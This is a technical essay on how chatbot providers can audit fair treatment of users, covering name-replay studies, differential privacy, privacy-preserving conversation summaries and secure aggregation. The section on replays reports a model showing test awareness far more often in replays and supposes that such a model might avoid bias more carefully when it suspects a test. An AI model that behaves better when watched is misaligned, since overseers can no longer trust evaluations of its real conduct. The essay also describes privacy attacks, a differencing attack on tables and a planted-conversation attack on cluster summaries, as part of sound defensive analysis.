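The gender results are the most reliable. The low figures for race are harder to interpret, because they could reflect fair treatment or a judge that fails to detect what people would find offensive. These two explanations are nearly impossible to tell apart in the comparison of Hispanic and White users.

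The judge's errors could be large in individual cases. One user wanted a short bio of someone who loves reading. ChatGPT used "her" for Kimberly and "he" for James in otherwise similar answers. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means a stereotype is certain, the judge rated the pair 0.94 and people rated it 0.10. Subtracting the reverse rate can't remove this kind of error, because the pronouns follow the name every time.

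Even the 0.86 for gender may overstate how well the judge performs. The researchers chose pairs from across the judge's whole range of ratings, including extreme cases, and favoured short prompts and answers. In ordinary traffic, nearly all pairs are rated close to zero, and a judge that can tell blatant stereotypes from neutral answers may still grade borderline ones poorly.

Using a judge from another company would avoid having OpenAI's model grade OpenAI's models. Eloundou and colleagues tried Llama and Claude models and concluded that none agreed with people substantially better than GPT-4o did. This is true for gender, but on Hispanic–White pairs the largest Llama model reached a correlation of 0.69, twice GPT-4o's. That advantage could be partly luck, since there were only 43 such pairs, but choosing a judge separately for each comparison would still be sensible.

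### What the replay could not measure

The researchers replayed only the first message of each conversation, because if the first answer changes, the user might have written something different next, and the rest of the stored conversation no longer fits. The results therefore exclude any differences in treatment that build up over a long exchange.

ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time, so the effect OpenAI measured could not occur in most of the others. Because OpenAI's replay changed only the name, it also could not detect the effects of other cues, such as the user's dialect or a job saved in ChatGPT's memory.

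The method can also test cues other than names. In a smaller experiment, the researchers used profiles such as "I'm a woman. I live in Canada." This explicit statement led to fewer stereotypes than a woman's name did, so an auditor can't assume that the most obvious cue has the largest effect. Profiles that mentioned a hearing or visual impairment had little effect on most tasks, but a larger effect on career advice.

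The 66 tasks covered only 30% of prompts. The overall rate of below 0.1% includes the other 70%, but an average can hide a serious problem in an uncommon task. A task that made up 0.5% of requests and had a stereotype rate of 10% would add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate. The study also covered only English text from paying subscribers, and left out chats that OpenAI did not have permission to analyse. People who refuse permission may well use the assistant differently.

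Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the study on the same prompts. Eloundou and colleagues published the system prompts for custom instructions so that others could repeat the procedure through the API, and the public chats they used cover many of the same subjects as private ones. But the API could not fully reproduce ChatGPT's memory, and the stereotype rate was about twice as high with memory as with custom instructions. An outsider who followed the published procedure would probably have underestimated the problem users faced.

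### What OpenAI has reported since

Providers often release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's safety tests. In the 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI included a shorter test based on the 2024 study. A simulated user introduces themselves with a name such as Ashley or Brian, the model says hello, and the user makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." The test has more than 600 prompts, compares only male and female names, and still uses GPT-4o as the judge.

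OpenAI chose prompts on which GPT-4o mini had shown a lot of bias. This is reasonable for a small test, because at a rate of 0.1%, 600 ordinary prompts would produce less than one stereotype on average. OpenAI considers the chosen prompts about ten times as hard as normal traffic, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in ordinary use. The scores, where lower is better, were 0.0128 for GPT-5.1, 0.00997 for GPT-5.2, 0.0088 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0112 for GPT-5.5.

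GPT-5.5's score is 27% higher than its predecessor's. OpenAI describes it as within the confidence interval of GPT-5.4's score, but does not report the interval. A rough calculation supports this. If each prompt supplied one pair of answers, and reverse stereotypes were a tenth as common as forward ones, two models' scores would have to differ by about 0.004 for the difference to be statistically significant. The actual difference is 0.0024. But this also means the test could not reliably detect a one-third rise in bias from one model to the next.

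The scores are also hard to reconcile with the earlier study. If they are proportions, 0.0112 means a stereotype rate of about 1.1% in ordinary use, more than ten times the rate OpenAI found in 2024. The newer models may be worse, a name in a greeting just before the request may have a stronger effect than one in a stored profile, or the prompts may be far more than ten times as hard as normal ones. The scores are useful for comparing the four models with one another, but not for estimating what users experience.

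Because the prompts were chosen by their effect on GPT-4o mini, some of them will have scored badly by chance, and almost any other model will look better on them. A newer model may also show bias on requests where GPT-4o mini showed none, and a fixed set of old prompts would miss it. OpenAI repeated the test for GPT-5.6 and presented the result only as a chart.

| | 2024 replay | Test of GPT-5.5 |
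|---|---|---|
| Cue | Name in memory or custom instructions | Name in a greeting |
| Groups | Two genders, four races | Two genders |
| Prompts | 1.1 million from real users | Over 600 chosen for difficulty |
| Results | Overall and by task | One score per model |
| Intervals | On the charts | Mentioned, not printed |
| Check on the judge | 454 people | Relies on the 2024 check |

OpenAI took another approach in its 2025 evaluation of political bias, which used an automated system the company had built, Fox News reported. The evaluation used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each worded from five political perspectives, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests*. A model judge checked the answers for five faults, including one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals and the model expressing political opinions of its own. GPT-5 scored about 30%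 better than GPT-4o and o3. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* noted that OpenAI ran the evaluation itself.

These prompts differ in their wording, so the test measures how an assistant handles loaded questions more than how it treats different people who ask the same one. *OpenAI Reports 30% Reduction in Political Bias with GPT-5* also gives OpenAI's estimate that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias. But a count of biased answers could miss the softer corrections that Bisbee and colleagues found ChatGPT giving to conservatives, because each answer looks acceptable on its own. OpenAI could detect such differences by replaying each real political question twice, once with a liberal memory attached and once with a conservative one, and comparing the two answers.

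### Replays for other purposes

OpenAI also replays de-identified user conversations to predict how a new model will behave after release, including how often it will produce disallowed content. These replays have exposed two weaknesses that a fairness replay could share.

Replayed conversations do not quite reproduce real use. When OpenAI looked for deceptive behaviour, GPT-5.4 Thinking showed different rates in real conversations and in replays drawn from the same kind of traffic. OpenAI acknowledges that its estimates are probably biased as a result. It also suspects that removing personal details from the conversations made some answers look like fabrications, and that this may have affected its two models unequally.

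A comparison between names is less vulnerable to such errors, because the assistant responds to the same altered text in both cases and many of the errors should cancel. A provider could check the replay by running some messages with nothing changed. If the new answers differ systematically from the original ones, even though the same version of the assistant gave both, the replay is missing something.

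The other weakness is that the model may detect that it is being tested. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. A model that detects signs of a test might avoid stereotypes more carefully than it does with customers. Replaying coding tasks requires simulated tools, which may reveal the test, so replays of ordinary chats could be harder to detect.

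A fairness audit could also test answers beyond the first message by using the method of the Astra replay, in which OpenAI kept the whole earlier conversation fixed and generated only the model's next turn. The audit would change the stored name just before the last answer. The earlier answers would still be those the assistant gave under the original name, so the audit would miss any effect that had accumulated over the conversation. But it would at least include the long, personal exchanges that the 2024 study left out.

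### What a useful report would contain

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* gives outsiders much more to work with than a single score in a system card, but a provider can't write a paper of that length for every release. A short report could still be informative if each result came with enough context to interpret it. An invented entry might read:

On 20,000 real prompts for career advice, with female and male names in memory, the net stereotype rate was 0.31% (95% interval 0.22% to 0.40%). The previous model's rate was 0.35%. The correlation between the judge's ratings and those of human raters on this task was 0.81.

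The entry names the cue and where the assistant stores it, because the 2024 study found that the storage location alone could double the effect. It also gives the source of the prompts, because a rate from real traffic describes what users experience, while a rate from prompts chosen for difficulty is useful mainly for comparing models. Given the interval, the improvement from 0.35% could easily be due to chance.

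The human check has to cover the groups, languages and tasks in the report, and the provider should repeat it as models change. OpenAI's 2026 tests rely on a comparison with human raters that was done on answers from 2024 models. Newer models may show subtler forms of bias that neither GPT-4o nor the original raters had to judge.

To track changes over time, a provider could test each new model on both a fixed set of prompts, for direct comparison with older models, and a fresh sample of recent traffic, to catch new problems. The report should give the exact version of every model. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its figures for older models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch, so a model's score can change between cards even though its name stays the same.

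A report should list the differences in treatment the provider intends, so that auditors don't mistake them for faults and users can object to them. OpenAI discloses several in the Astra card. The model applies stricter rules on subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and romantic roleplay when a user is known or predicted to be under 18. It also refuses a wider range of requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. Another safeguard combines warning signs from several of a user's conversations.

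Each of these rules depends on a guess about the user, so a report should also state how often the guess is wrong and for whom. OpenAI's tests for teenagers measure how consistently Astra applies the stricter rules, but they don't measure how often adults get those rules by mistake.

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends requiring both the companies that supply models and those that deploy them to gather fairness information. A supplier's test of the bare model can't replace a test of the finished assistant. OpenAI both supplies the model behind ChatGPT and deploys the assistant, so it would need to specify in its report which one it had tested.

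Such a report would still be the provider's own account, and whether anyone can verify it is a separate problem. Results for each task, group and cue are more useful than one average, but the finer the breakdown, the fewer people each number covers and the more it can reveal about them.

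## How differential privacy works and which gaps remain visible

A provider that reports results by task, group and cue has to make sure nobody can use them to work out what one person asked. Removing names isn't enough, since Zaman and Garimella found that a model could often guess a donor's country and gender from what remained. Publishing figures only for groups above a minimum size, as many organisations do, also fails because two large groups can differ by a single person.

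Suppose a provider requires at least 100 people per group and publishes these two rows for a small town:

| Users in the town | Asked about addiction | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | 214 | 9 |
| Under 90 | 213 | 8 |

Subtracting one row from the other reveals that exactly one person aged 90 or over asked about addiction, and that the assistant refused. Anyone who knows the town's only user of that age can now tell what she asked about. Privacy researchers call this a differencing attack. A minimum of 200 people would not have prevented it. The provider could check each new table against its earlier ones, but that gets hard with thousands of figures, and the provider can't know what a reader has learned elsewhere.

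Percentages allow the same subtraction. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations in which user frustration was rated "low" in 70% and "medium" in 29%. Even if Anthropic suppresses the last category for being too small, a reader can tell that one conversation was rated "high". Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it exposes something about an identifiable person or group. That seems fair for a frustration rating, but the same subtraction exposed the woman in the small town.

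### The definition

Differential privacy deals with this by adding chance to the published figures. Take a data set D and another, D′, that is identical except that one person's record is missing. A procedure M that turns data into published results satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

Pr[M(D) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in E]

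and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Here e is the constant 2.718. With ε = 1, no result can be more than 2.7 times as likely with the woman's record as without it. With ε = 0.1 the limit is 1.1 times, and with ε = 10 it is about 22,000 times.

The definition also limits what a reader can learn about whether a particular user's record is in the data. A reader who starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely can be at most 73% sure of either after seeing the results at ε = 1, and at most 52.5% sure at ε = 0.1. At ε = 10 the maximum is 99.995%, which is almost no limit. These limits hold even if the reader already knows everybody else's record. They don't cover conclusions drawn from general patterns. If a report shows that an assistant refuses nearly all questions about addiction, a reader can guess that it refused this user's question, whether or not her record was in the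 data.

Many systems use a looser version that adds a tiny number, delta, to the right-hand side, so the limit can fail in very rare cases.

### Laplace noise

For a count, the simplest way to satisfy the definition is the Laplace mechanism. It adds a random number z from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides:

density of z = (1/2b) × e^(−|z|/b), where b = Δ/ε

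Δ is the sensitivity, the most one person can change the count. If each person is counted once, Δ is 1, so adding or removing someone shifts the true count, and with it the peak of the distribution, by at most 1. The chance of any particular published number therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(1/b), which equals e^ε, as the definition requires.

The typical size of the noise (its standard deviation) is √2 × b, or 1.4 at ε = 1 and 14 at ε = 0.1. If the provider had published the town's two refusal counts with ε = 0.5 each, the noise in their difference would have had a standard deviation of 4, which would have hidden the true difference of 1.

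The noise is the same size whether the count is 9 or 9 million, so it hardly affects large totals. It also averages to zero and has a known scale, so an auditor can include it in the margin of error if the provider publishes ε and the method.

### Limits on each person, and a budget for everyone

A heavy user might have 400 refusals in a year. If all of them counted, Δ would be 400 and the noise would be 400 times as large. The provider therefore has to limit each person's contribution, for example by drawing one request at random from each user. This changes what the refusal rate means, because someone who chats all day then counts no more than someone who asks one question a week.

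A provider can instead protect single conversations, so that D and D′ differ by one conversation. The noise stays small, but someone with k conversations in the data is protected only at k × ε. At ε = 1 per conversation, the average InVivoGPT donor's whole history would be protected only at ε = 461, which is no meaningful guarantee. An illness that comes up in 50 conversations would be protected only at ε = 50. A value of epsilon therefore means little unless the provider also states what it covers.

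According to Damien Desfontaines's blog *Ted is writing things*, Apple's system for learning new words from people's keyboards uses ε = 16 to protect what one user contributes in one day. For somebody who contributes every day, ε adds up to 480 over a 30-day month.

Epsilon adds up across results as well as days. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, explain that running two procedures on the same data, each with parameter ε, protects people only at 2ε. A provider that wants to keep everyone's total at 1 and plans to publish ten figures can spend 0.1 on each, and then has to stop. (More careful accounting lets the total grow more slowly over many figures, at the cost of a small delta.)

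Further calculations on figures that already contain noise don't weaken the protection. Privacy loss also doesn't add up across figures about separate sets of people. If each user belongs to only one group, the provider can publish a refusal count for every group at ε = 1, and each person's total ε is still 1.

### A refusal audit with noise

In the earlier example, an assistant refuses 2.0% of one group's requests and 2.2% of another's. We assume that the group sizes are public and that each person contributes one yes-or-no value for whether the assistant refused their request.

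With a million people per group, the provider counts about 20,000 refusals in one group and 22,000 in the other, a gap of 0.2 percentage points between the two rates. It adds Laplace noise at ε = 1, which typically changes each count by one or two and the gap by 0.0002 points. Sampling error, from having observed these people and not others, is about 0.02 points, a hundred times as much. The gap is about 10 standard errors from zero, so the audit would find it practically every time.

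This is central differential privacy, in which one party holds everyone's true values and adds noise to the totals. Users have to trust that party, although cryptography or sealed hardware can hide the data from it, as the next section explains.

Local differential privacy removes the need for that trust by adding the noise on each user's device. For a yes-or-no value, the usual method is randomised response, which survey researchers devised for embarrassing questions. Each device reports the true value with probability

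p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and the opposite value otherwise. At ε = 1, p is 73%. A report of "refused" then proves very little about one user, since only about 5% of the people with such a report would really have had a refusal. The auditor can still estimate the rate for the whole group, because the share of false reports is known:

true rate = (reported rate − 0.269) / 0.462

The reported rates would be about 27.82% and 27.91%. Many of the reports would be false, and the gap between the reported rates would be less than half its true size. After the correction, the standard error of the gap is 0.137 points, so the gap of 0.2 points is about 1.5 standard errors from zero. An audit of two million people would find it significant only about three times in ten. Raising that chance to 80% would take 3.7 million people per group, compared with 80,600 without noise.

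A larger epsilon would help, but at Apple's setting of 16, randomised response would flip only about one answer in nine million. That would give almost no protection to a single yes-or-no value.

Now suppose there are 500 people in each group, and the provider has divided a total budget of 1 equally among ten questions, leaving ε = 0.1 for refusals. The true refusal counts would be about 10 and 11, and the noise in each would have a standard deviation of 14. A published count would be negative nearly one time in five. The provider should leave it negative, because replacing negative counts with zero would make small groups' refusal rates look too high. The noise in the gap between the two groups' refusal rates would have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, compared with a sampling error of 0.9.

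| People per group | Who adds the noise | ε | Sampling error | Privacy noise | Gap of 0.2 points, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | Provider | 1 | 0.02 points | 0.0002 points | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | Each device | 1 | 0.02 points | 0.136 points | 1.5 |
| 500 | Provider | 0.1 | 0.9 points | 4 points | 0.05 |

### Small minorities

With 500 people per group, an auditor could not have found a gap of 0.2 percentage points even without noise. The noise does more harm by hiding large gaps. If the assistant refused 7% of the second group's requests, the gap of 5 points would be 3.8 standard errors from zero without noise but only 1.2 with it, so the auditor could not distinguish a serious difference in treatment from random variation.

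When the provider adds the noise, the noise in the gap has size 2/(nε), where n is the number of people in each group. It shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so privacy noise matters most in small groups. At these refusal rates, the two are equal when each group has about 100 people if ε = 1, or about 9,700 people if ε = 0.1.

Groups shrink quickly when an audit combines characteristics. Suppose a provider has data on a million users and divides them by two genders, four races, five age bands and the 66 tasks that OpenAI used in 2024. That makes 2,640 groups averaging 379 people each. Older Hispanic women who ask for career advice might number a few dozen. Dividing people this way uses no extra epsilon if each person is in only one group, but the noise in each group stays the same while the number of people falls.

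Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, tested how much noise an audit can tolerate. They built models that predicted reoffending in Georgia and public health insurance coverage in New York, then compared racial groups using only tables of right and wrong predictions with Laplace noise added. With 1,000 people, the results were reliable at an ε of about 0.5 or more. Above 5,000 people, 0.05 was enough. Individual records that the organisation had trimmed or altered to protect privacy often gave misleading results, so noisy totals were better to request.

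These thresholds are probably too optimistic for an audit of refusals. More than half of the people in the Georgia data reoffended, and for an outcome that common, sampling error with 500 people per group is about 3 points. Adding 0.8 points of noise, as at ε = 0.5, makes little difference. When only 2% of requests end in a refusal, sampling error falls to 0.9 points, and the same noise is nearly as large. Zaccour and colleagues warn about small and intersecting groups.

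One way to recover some of what the noise hides is to pool a year's data, which helps if it brings in new people. With 500 new users in each group every month, a year gives 6,000 per group, and at ε = 0.1 the noise in the gap falls from 4 points to 0.33. If the same 500 people contribute every month, each of them can change the total by 12 instead of 1, and the noise in the gap stays at 4 points. Pooling also averages over several versions of the assistant, so it can hide a fault that lasted two months.

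Asking fewer questions is often the better remedy. If the provider in the example used its whole budget on refusals, ε would be 1 and the noise would fall from 4 points to 0.4. The 5-point gap would then be 3.7 standard errors from zero, almost as clear as without noise. But the auditor would have to choose the most important question in advance and give up the other nine.

The provider can also choose a larger epsilon. In practice, attackers rarely know everything about everyone else, so real protection is usually better than the worst case. But people in small minorities are the easiest to recognise, and a provider that raises epsilon only for them gives them weaker protection than everybody else. For groups of several hundred, an epsilon of about 1 per person, divided among a few high-stakes comparisons, seems a sensible compromise. For groups of a few dozen, no setting gives both a useful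 figure and a strong privacy guarantee.

A replay avoids much of this problem because the auditor assigns the cue. To test how the assistant treats users with Hispanic names, the provider can attach those names to anybody's request, so the size of the audit doesn't depend on how many Hispanic users there are. Each person contributes one comparison, scored 1, 0 or −1. With 20,000 requests from different people and ε = 1, the noise in the average is 0.007 points, which is negligible next to the 0.18-point-wide interval in the invented report entry above. OpenAI could have protected its 2024 results in this way with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the average describes everyone's requests, not those of Hispanic users in particular.

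### Summaries of open text

Someone has to decide what to count before counting it. Providers also want descriptions in words of what people discuss, and it is much less obvious how to add noise to a sentence than to a count.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic studies conversations without showing them to analysts. Claude summarises an attribute of each conversation, such as the task. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers and groups similar ones into clusters. Claude then writes a title and a short description for each cluster, and analysts browse the descriptions. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

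Clio has four layers of privacy protection. Claude is instructed to omit private details, first from the conversation summaries and then from the cluster descriptions. Clio also drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a model reviews the remaining descriptions and removes any that contain private information. None of these layers sets a mathematical limit on what a reader can learn. Tamkin and colleagues thought formal guarantees were difficult to apply to rich text and relied on tests instead. In a test on 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions.

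In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) tested how such summaries can leak by accident. He planted recognisable strings, such as invented email addresses, in 60% of 3,000 artificial conversations, then clustered the conversations and searched the summaries for the strings. Summaries that quoted examples leaked at least one string in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. When he required at least 25 conversations per cluster and had software delete anything that looked like an identifier, nothing leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

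The high leak rate is to be expected from summaries that copy users' words, which Clio's are not meant to do. The defence's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the deletion software had patterns for the planted strings. The test counts only exact copies, so it would miss a description such as "a teacher in a small town who is leaving her husband", which could identify someone without naming them.

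Deliberate attacks are a harder test. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, ran a copy of Clio on their own computers, using public chats and 100 artificial medical conversations. Their attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data. From the published descriptions, the attacker learned the person's illness in up to 65% of cases and almost never named the wrong one. A minimum cluster size doesn't prevent this, because the attacker's own conversations can make up most of the cluster. In a later test, the model meant to remove clusters that reveal private information caught none of 163 successful attacks and gave more than half of those descriptions its best privacy rating.

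The 65% comes from a version of Clio running on Qwen, a Chinese model. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions, the share was 17%. Among 100,000 conversations it was 2%, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. Anthropic considers the attack impractical because an outsider doesn't know when it will sample conversations or what it will study, and because staff review every description before release. At Anthropic's request, privacy specialists at Imperial College London also spent two weeks trying to identify users from published clusters, and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not cover attackers who plant conversations, and that outside researchers who use the tool, or their acquaintances, may know a study's design in advance. Clio's descriptions are probably safe for nearly everyone, but Anthropic can't quantify the remaining risk.

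### Summaries with a guarantee

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with an epsilon, built by Google researchers. The system adds noise when it finds the centres of the clusters and again when it measures their sizes, then drops the small clusters. For each sampled conversation, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list. The system counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts. Another model then writes the cluster's description from those keywords, without seeing the conversations. Because the keywords were chosen using noisy counts, this last step doesn't increase epsilon, whatever the model writes.

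The total epsilon is the sum of the epsilons used in each step. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simple copy of Clio on a public set of chats, then checked how many of the copy's topics Urania also found.

| Total ε, counting every step | Share of topics found |
|---|---|
| No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Even the strictest setting allows a factor of e^5, or about 150, and it cut the number of clusters from about 3,700 to 300. Liu and colleagues could not determine which topics disappeared. If the missing topics were the ones that small groups ask about, an audit based on the rest would miss the people it most needed to cover.

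A model judge preferred Urania's descriptions to those of the Clio copy in 62–70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence that Urania's descriptions are good, because both sets averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the judge scored them separately.

Knop and Liu also tried to detect from the results whether a particular conversation was in the data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the Clio copy. It was too weak an attack to separate the two systems clearly. The attack by Annamalai and colleagues did better. When their attacker named an illness from Clio's descriptions, it was right every time. Against Urania at ε = 25, it was right 15–51% of the time, depending on the model. At ε = 50 the figure was 58–100%, so a formal guarantee with a very large epsilon may protect nobody. (Kairouz helped to develop Urania, so he has a stake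 in this comparison.)

Much of Urania's loss comes from the clustering, because noise moves the centres to places with few or no conversations. *Calliope* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper from October, does without clustering. A model writes a summary and a few keywords for each document. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and keeps only the keywords above a threshold, so a name that occurs in one document is very unlikely to get through. A model then proposes topics based on the surviving keywords, sorts every document into one of them, and repeats the process within each topic to find narrower ones. With a very small epsilon, few keywords survive and the model has to propose topics from general knowledge, so the result is vague but still coherent.

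Cohen and colleagues compared the two systems at ε = 0.1, 1 and 10. Calliope did much better than Urania in a test where a judge saw five documents from a cluster and had to pick the matching description. In another test, the judge had to spot the one document that didn't belong, and the systems did about equally well. So Calliope's advantage is mainly in its descriptions, which human raters also tended to prefer. On the largest data set, Calliope cost about $175 to run, compared with $40 for Urania.

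The test data consisted of short commands and customer queries, tweets, film reviews and news articles, so Calliope's performance on long conversations with an assistant is unknown. Both systems protect single documents or conversations, and Cohen and colleagues leave protection for whole users to future work. For an audit, a provider could already protect whole users by drawing only one conversation from each.

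### From describing use to comparing treatment

All three systems were built to describe what people use assistants for. Clio comes closest to an audit because analysts can colour its clusters by the share of refusals or sort them by language. Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to concern care for the elderly. If Claude also refused more requests in Japanese, the difference in topics might be the reason.

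Since 2026, outsiders have been able to run their own questions through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations and received only categories and percentages. An auditor could ask whether Claude refused and what age or job, if any, was stated, then compare refusals between groups.

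The answers would need checking, because Tamkin and colleagues measured Clio's accuracy on topics, and Anthropic warns that nobody validated its judgements of Claude's behaviour in that work. If the question is what Claude did wrong, Claude will name a fault in every conversation, however trivial. Cluster sizes are also a poor measure of how common something is, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. An apparent difference between men and women could therefore come from how the software divided the conversations. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring frequency, and an audit needs the same categories for every group.

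A provider could combine the methods by drawing one conversation per user and using ε = 0.5 to find a list of topics with a system like Calliope. A model would then sort each conversation by topic and record whether the assistant refused. The provider would use another ε = 0.5 to publish noisy counts of refused and answered requests for every topic and group. Each person appears in only one of these counts, so publishing all of them uses only 0.5 and the total ε stays at 1.

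With a million people per group spread evenly over 300 topics, each topic would have about 3,300 people from each group. Privacy noise in the measured gap between groups would be 0.12 points and sampling error 0.35, so the audit could reliably find gaps of about 1.1 points within a topic. The privacy noise would reduce the audit's precision very little. The audit would still need to know which group each user belongs to, and people would have to check the model's labels in every group.

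Measuring differential treatment would still require a replay, and Urania's keyword method could help find differences that nobody had thought of. For each pair of answers, a model would choose up to five items from a list, such as "simpler language" or "more warnings", and the provider would publish noisy totals for each name. With 100,000 pairs from different users and ε = 1, the noise in each total would be about 0.007% of the pairs. A difference as small as the simpler language that OpenAI found in answers to women would be easily visible. The list would have to come from public chats or pass through a noisy threshold, because an item written from one private conversation could reveal that conversation's contents.

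## Secure aggregation and sealed hardware

Differential privacy limits what readers can learn from published figures, but someone still has to hold the raw data to calculate those figures. Outsiders have to trust the provider's figures if it does the calculation itself, while giving the job to an auditor exposes users' conversations to another party. Adding noise on each user's device avoids both problems but makes small differences in treatment much harder to detect.

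Two technologies can produce an accurate total without anyone seeing the individual values. Secure aggregation uses cryptography and is good at counting. A trusted execution environment uses special hardware and can also run a language model on private text before the counting starts.

### Adding up hidden numbers

Suppose an auditor wants to know how many of three volunteers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, had a request refused. Ana and Chloe did, so each has the value 1, and Ben has the value 0. Each pair privately agrees on a random number from 0 to 99, called a mask: 37 for Ana and Ben, 58 for Ana and Chloe, and 12 for Ben and Chloe. In each pair, the person whose name comes first alphabetically adds the mask to their value, and the other subtracts it from theirs. The arithmetic is modulo 100, so numbers wrap around at 100 as hours do on a clock.

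Ana sends 1 + 37 + 58 = 96

Ben sends 0 − 37 + 12 = −25, which becomes 75

Chloe sends 1 − 58 − 12 = −69, which becomes 31

The auditor adds 96, 75 and 31 to get 202, which is 2 modulo 100. This is the correct total because the masks cancel: one person added each mask and another subtracted it.

The auditor can't learn Ana's value from 96 alone, since a value of 0 with different masks would produce 96 just as often. But if Ben and Chloe both gave the auditor their masks, the auditor could subtract 37 and 58 from 96 and get her value, 1. The total can also expose individual values. Ben knows that his own value is 0, so from a total of 2 he can work out that the assistant refused both Ana and Chloe. A real audit would therefore need to include many more people and add noise to the total.

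The masks no longer cancel if somebody drops out. If Chloe's phone loses its connection before sending, the auditor gets 96 + 75 = 171, which reduces to 71. Ana and Ben could reveal the masks they shared with Chloe, 58 and 12, and the auditor could subtract them to get the correct total of 1 for the two of them. But either of them might also lose their connection before replying.

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) solved this in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* by having each phone derive its masks from a secret key and give pieces of that key to the other phones. If a phone drops out, any large enough set of the others can rebuild its key, but the pieces held by a smaller set reveal nothing about it.

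This creates a new risk if Chloe's message was only late. The auditor would already have her masks when 31 arrived, and 31 + 58 + 12 = 101 would expose her 1. Each phone therefore adds a private random number, say 45 for Chloe, which changes her message to 76, and shares out pieces of this number too. The other phones help recover either Chloe's masks or her private number, but never both. If her message comes late, the auditor can remove only the masks, which leaves a meaningless 46.

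For about 1,000 phones that each sent about a million numbers, the method used 1.73 times as much data as sending the numbers openly. An audit of refusals would send far fewer numbers, so the amount of data should not be an obstacle. Ensuring that the participants are real is harder. If the auditor had invented Ben and Chloe, it would know all of Ana's masks. The version of the method that protects against a dishonest server therefore needs a trusted third party to register everyone's identity.

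### False inputs

Nothing so far stops Chloe from sending 50 instead of 1. With thousands of participants, the auditor might not notice, and couldn't trace the error to her.

*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) splits each value among a few servers. With two servers, a 1 might become 64 and 37, which add up to 1 modulo 100. Each server adds up the pieces it receives from everyone and publishes only its total, and the two totals are added modulo 100 to get the answer. Each device also sends a proof, split in the same way, that its value is one of those allowed, such as 0 or 1. The servers check the proof together without seeing the value, so they can reject a value such as 50. They can't detect a volunteer who got a refusal but reports 0.

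Prio with five servers was 5.7 times slower than collecting the data with no privacy protection, while a system based on an older kind of proof was 267 times slower. A participant's device needed 26 milliseconds of computing for a survey of 434 true-or-false questions.

Each person's submitted value stays private as long as at least one server is run honestly, but the total is correct only if all of them are, because an operator can add any amount to its own server's total or subtract any amount from it. A provider that ran one of the servers couldn't read anyone's answers, but it could subtract 5,000 refusals from the total. The servers should therefore belong to organisations with no stake in the result.

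The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, is developing a standard for this kind of measurement. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with two servers, and *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies the cryptography. The working group had planned to submit the protocol for publication by December 2023. Draft 20 appeared on 21 October 2026, and the group has reached consensus, but the protocol document still needs a write-up and is held up by another document it refers to.

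Organisations can use secure aggregation before the standard is ready. Lib.rs' *Implementation of the Prio aggregation system core* (2023), a software catalogue entry, lists the code's use in Exposure Notifications Private Analytics, which gathered statistics from phones that warned people of contact with Covid.

Secure aggregation would suit donated histories. The program described earlier reduces each of a donor's conversations to a row of features. It could then count the rows by topic and outcome, label the table of counts with the donor's stated group, and send the table in pieces to two servers. Researchers would get the refusal rate for every topic and group without seeing anyone's rows.

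### Why sums are not enough

Barnes and colleagues list averages, medians, histograms and linear regression among the statistics that can be computed from sums, but each device must first turn its data into numbers. For conversations, this requires judging the text. Counting refusals, for example, requires deciding whether "I'd suggest asking a pharmacist" is one.

A small model on the user's device could do the judging, but *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) points out that models small enough for a phone limit the quality of the results and can put a heavy load on the device.

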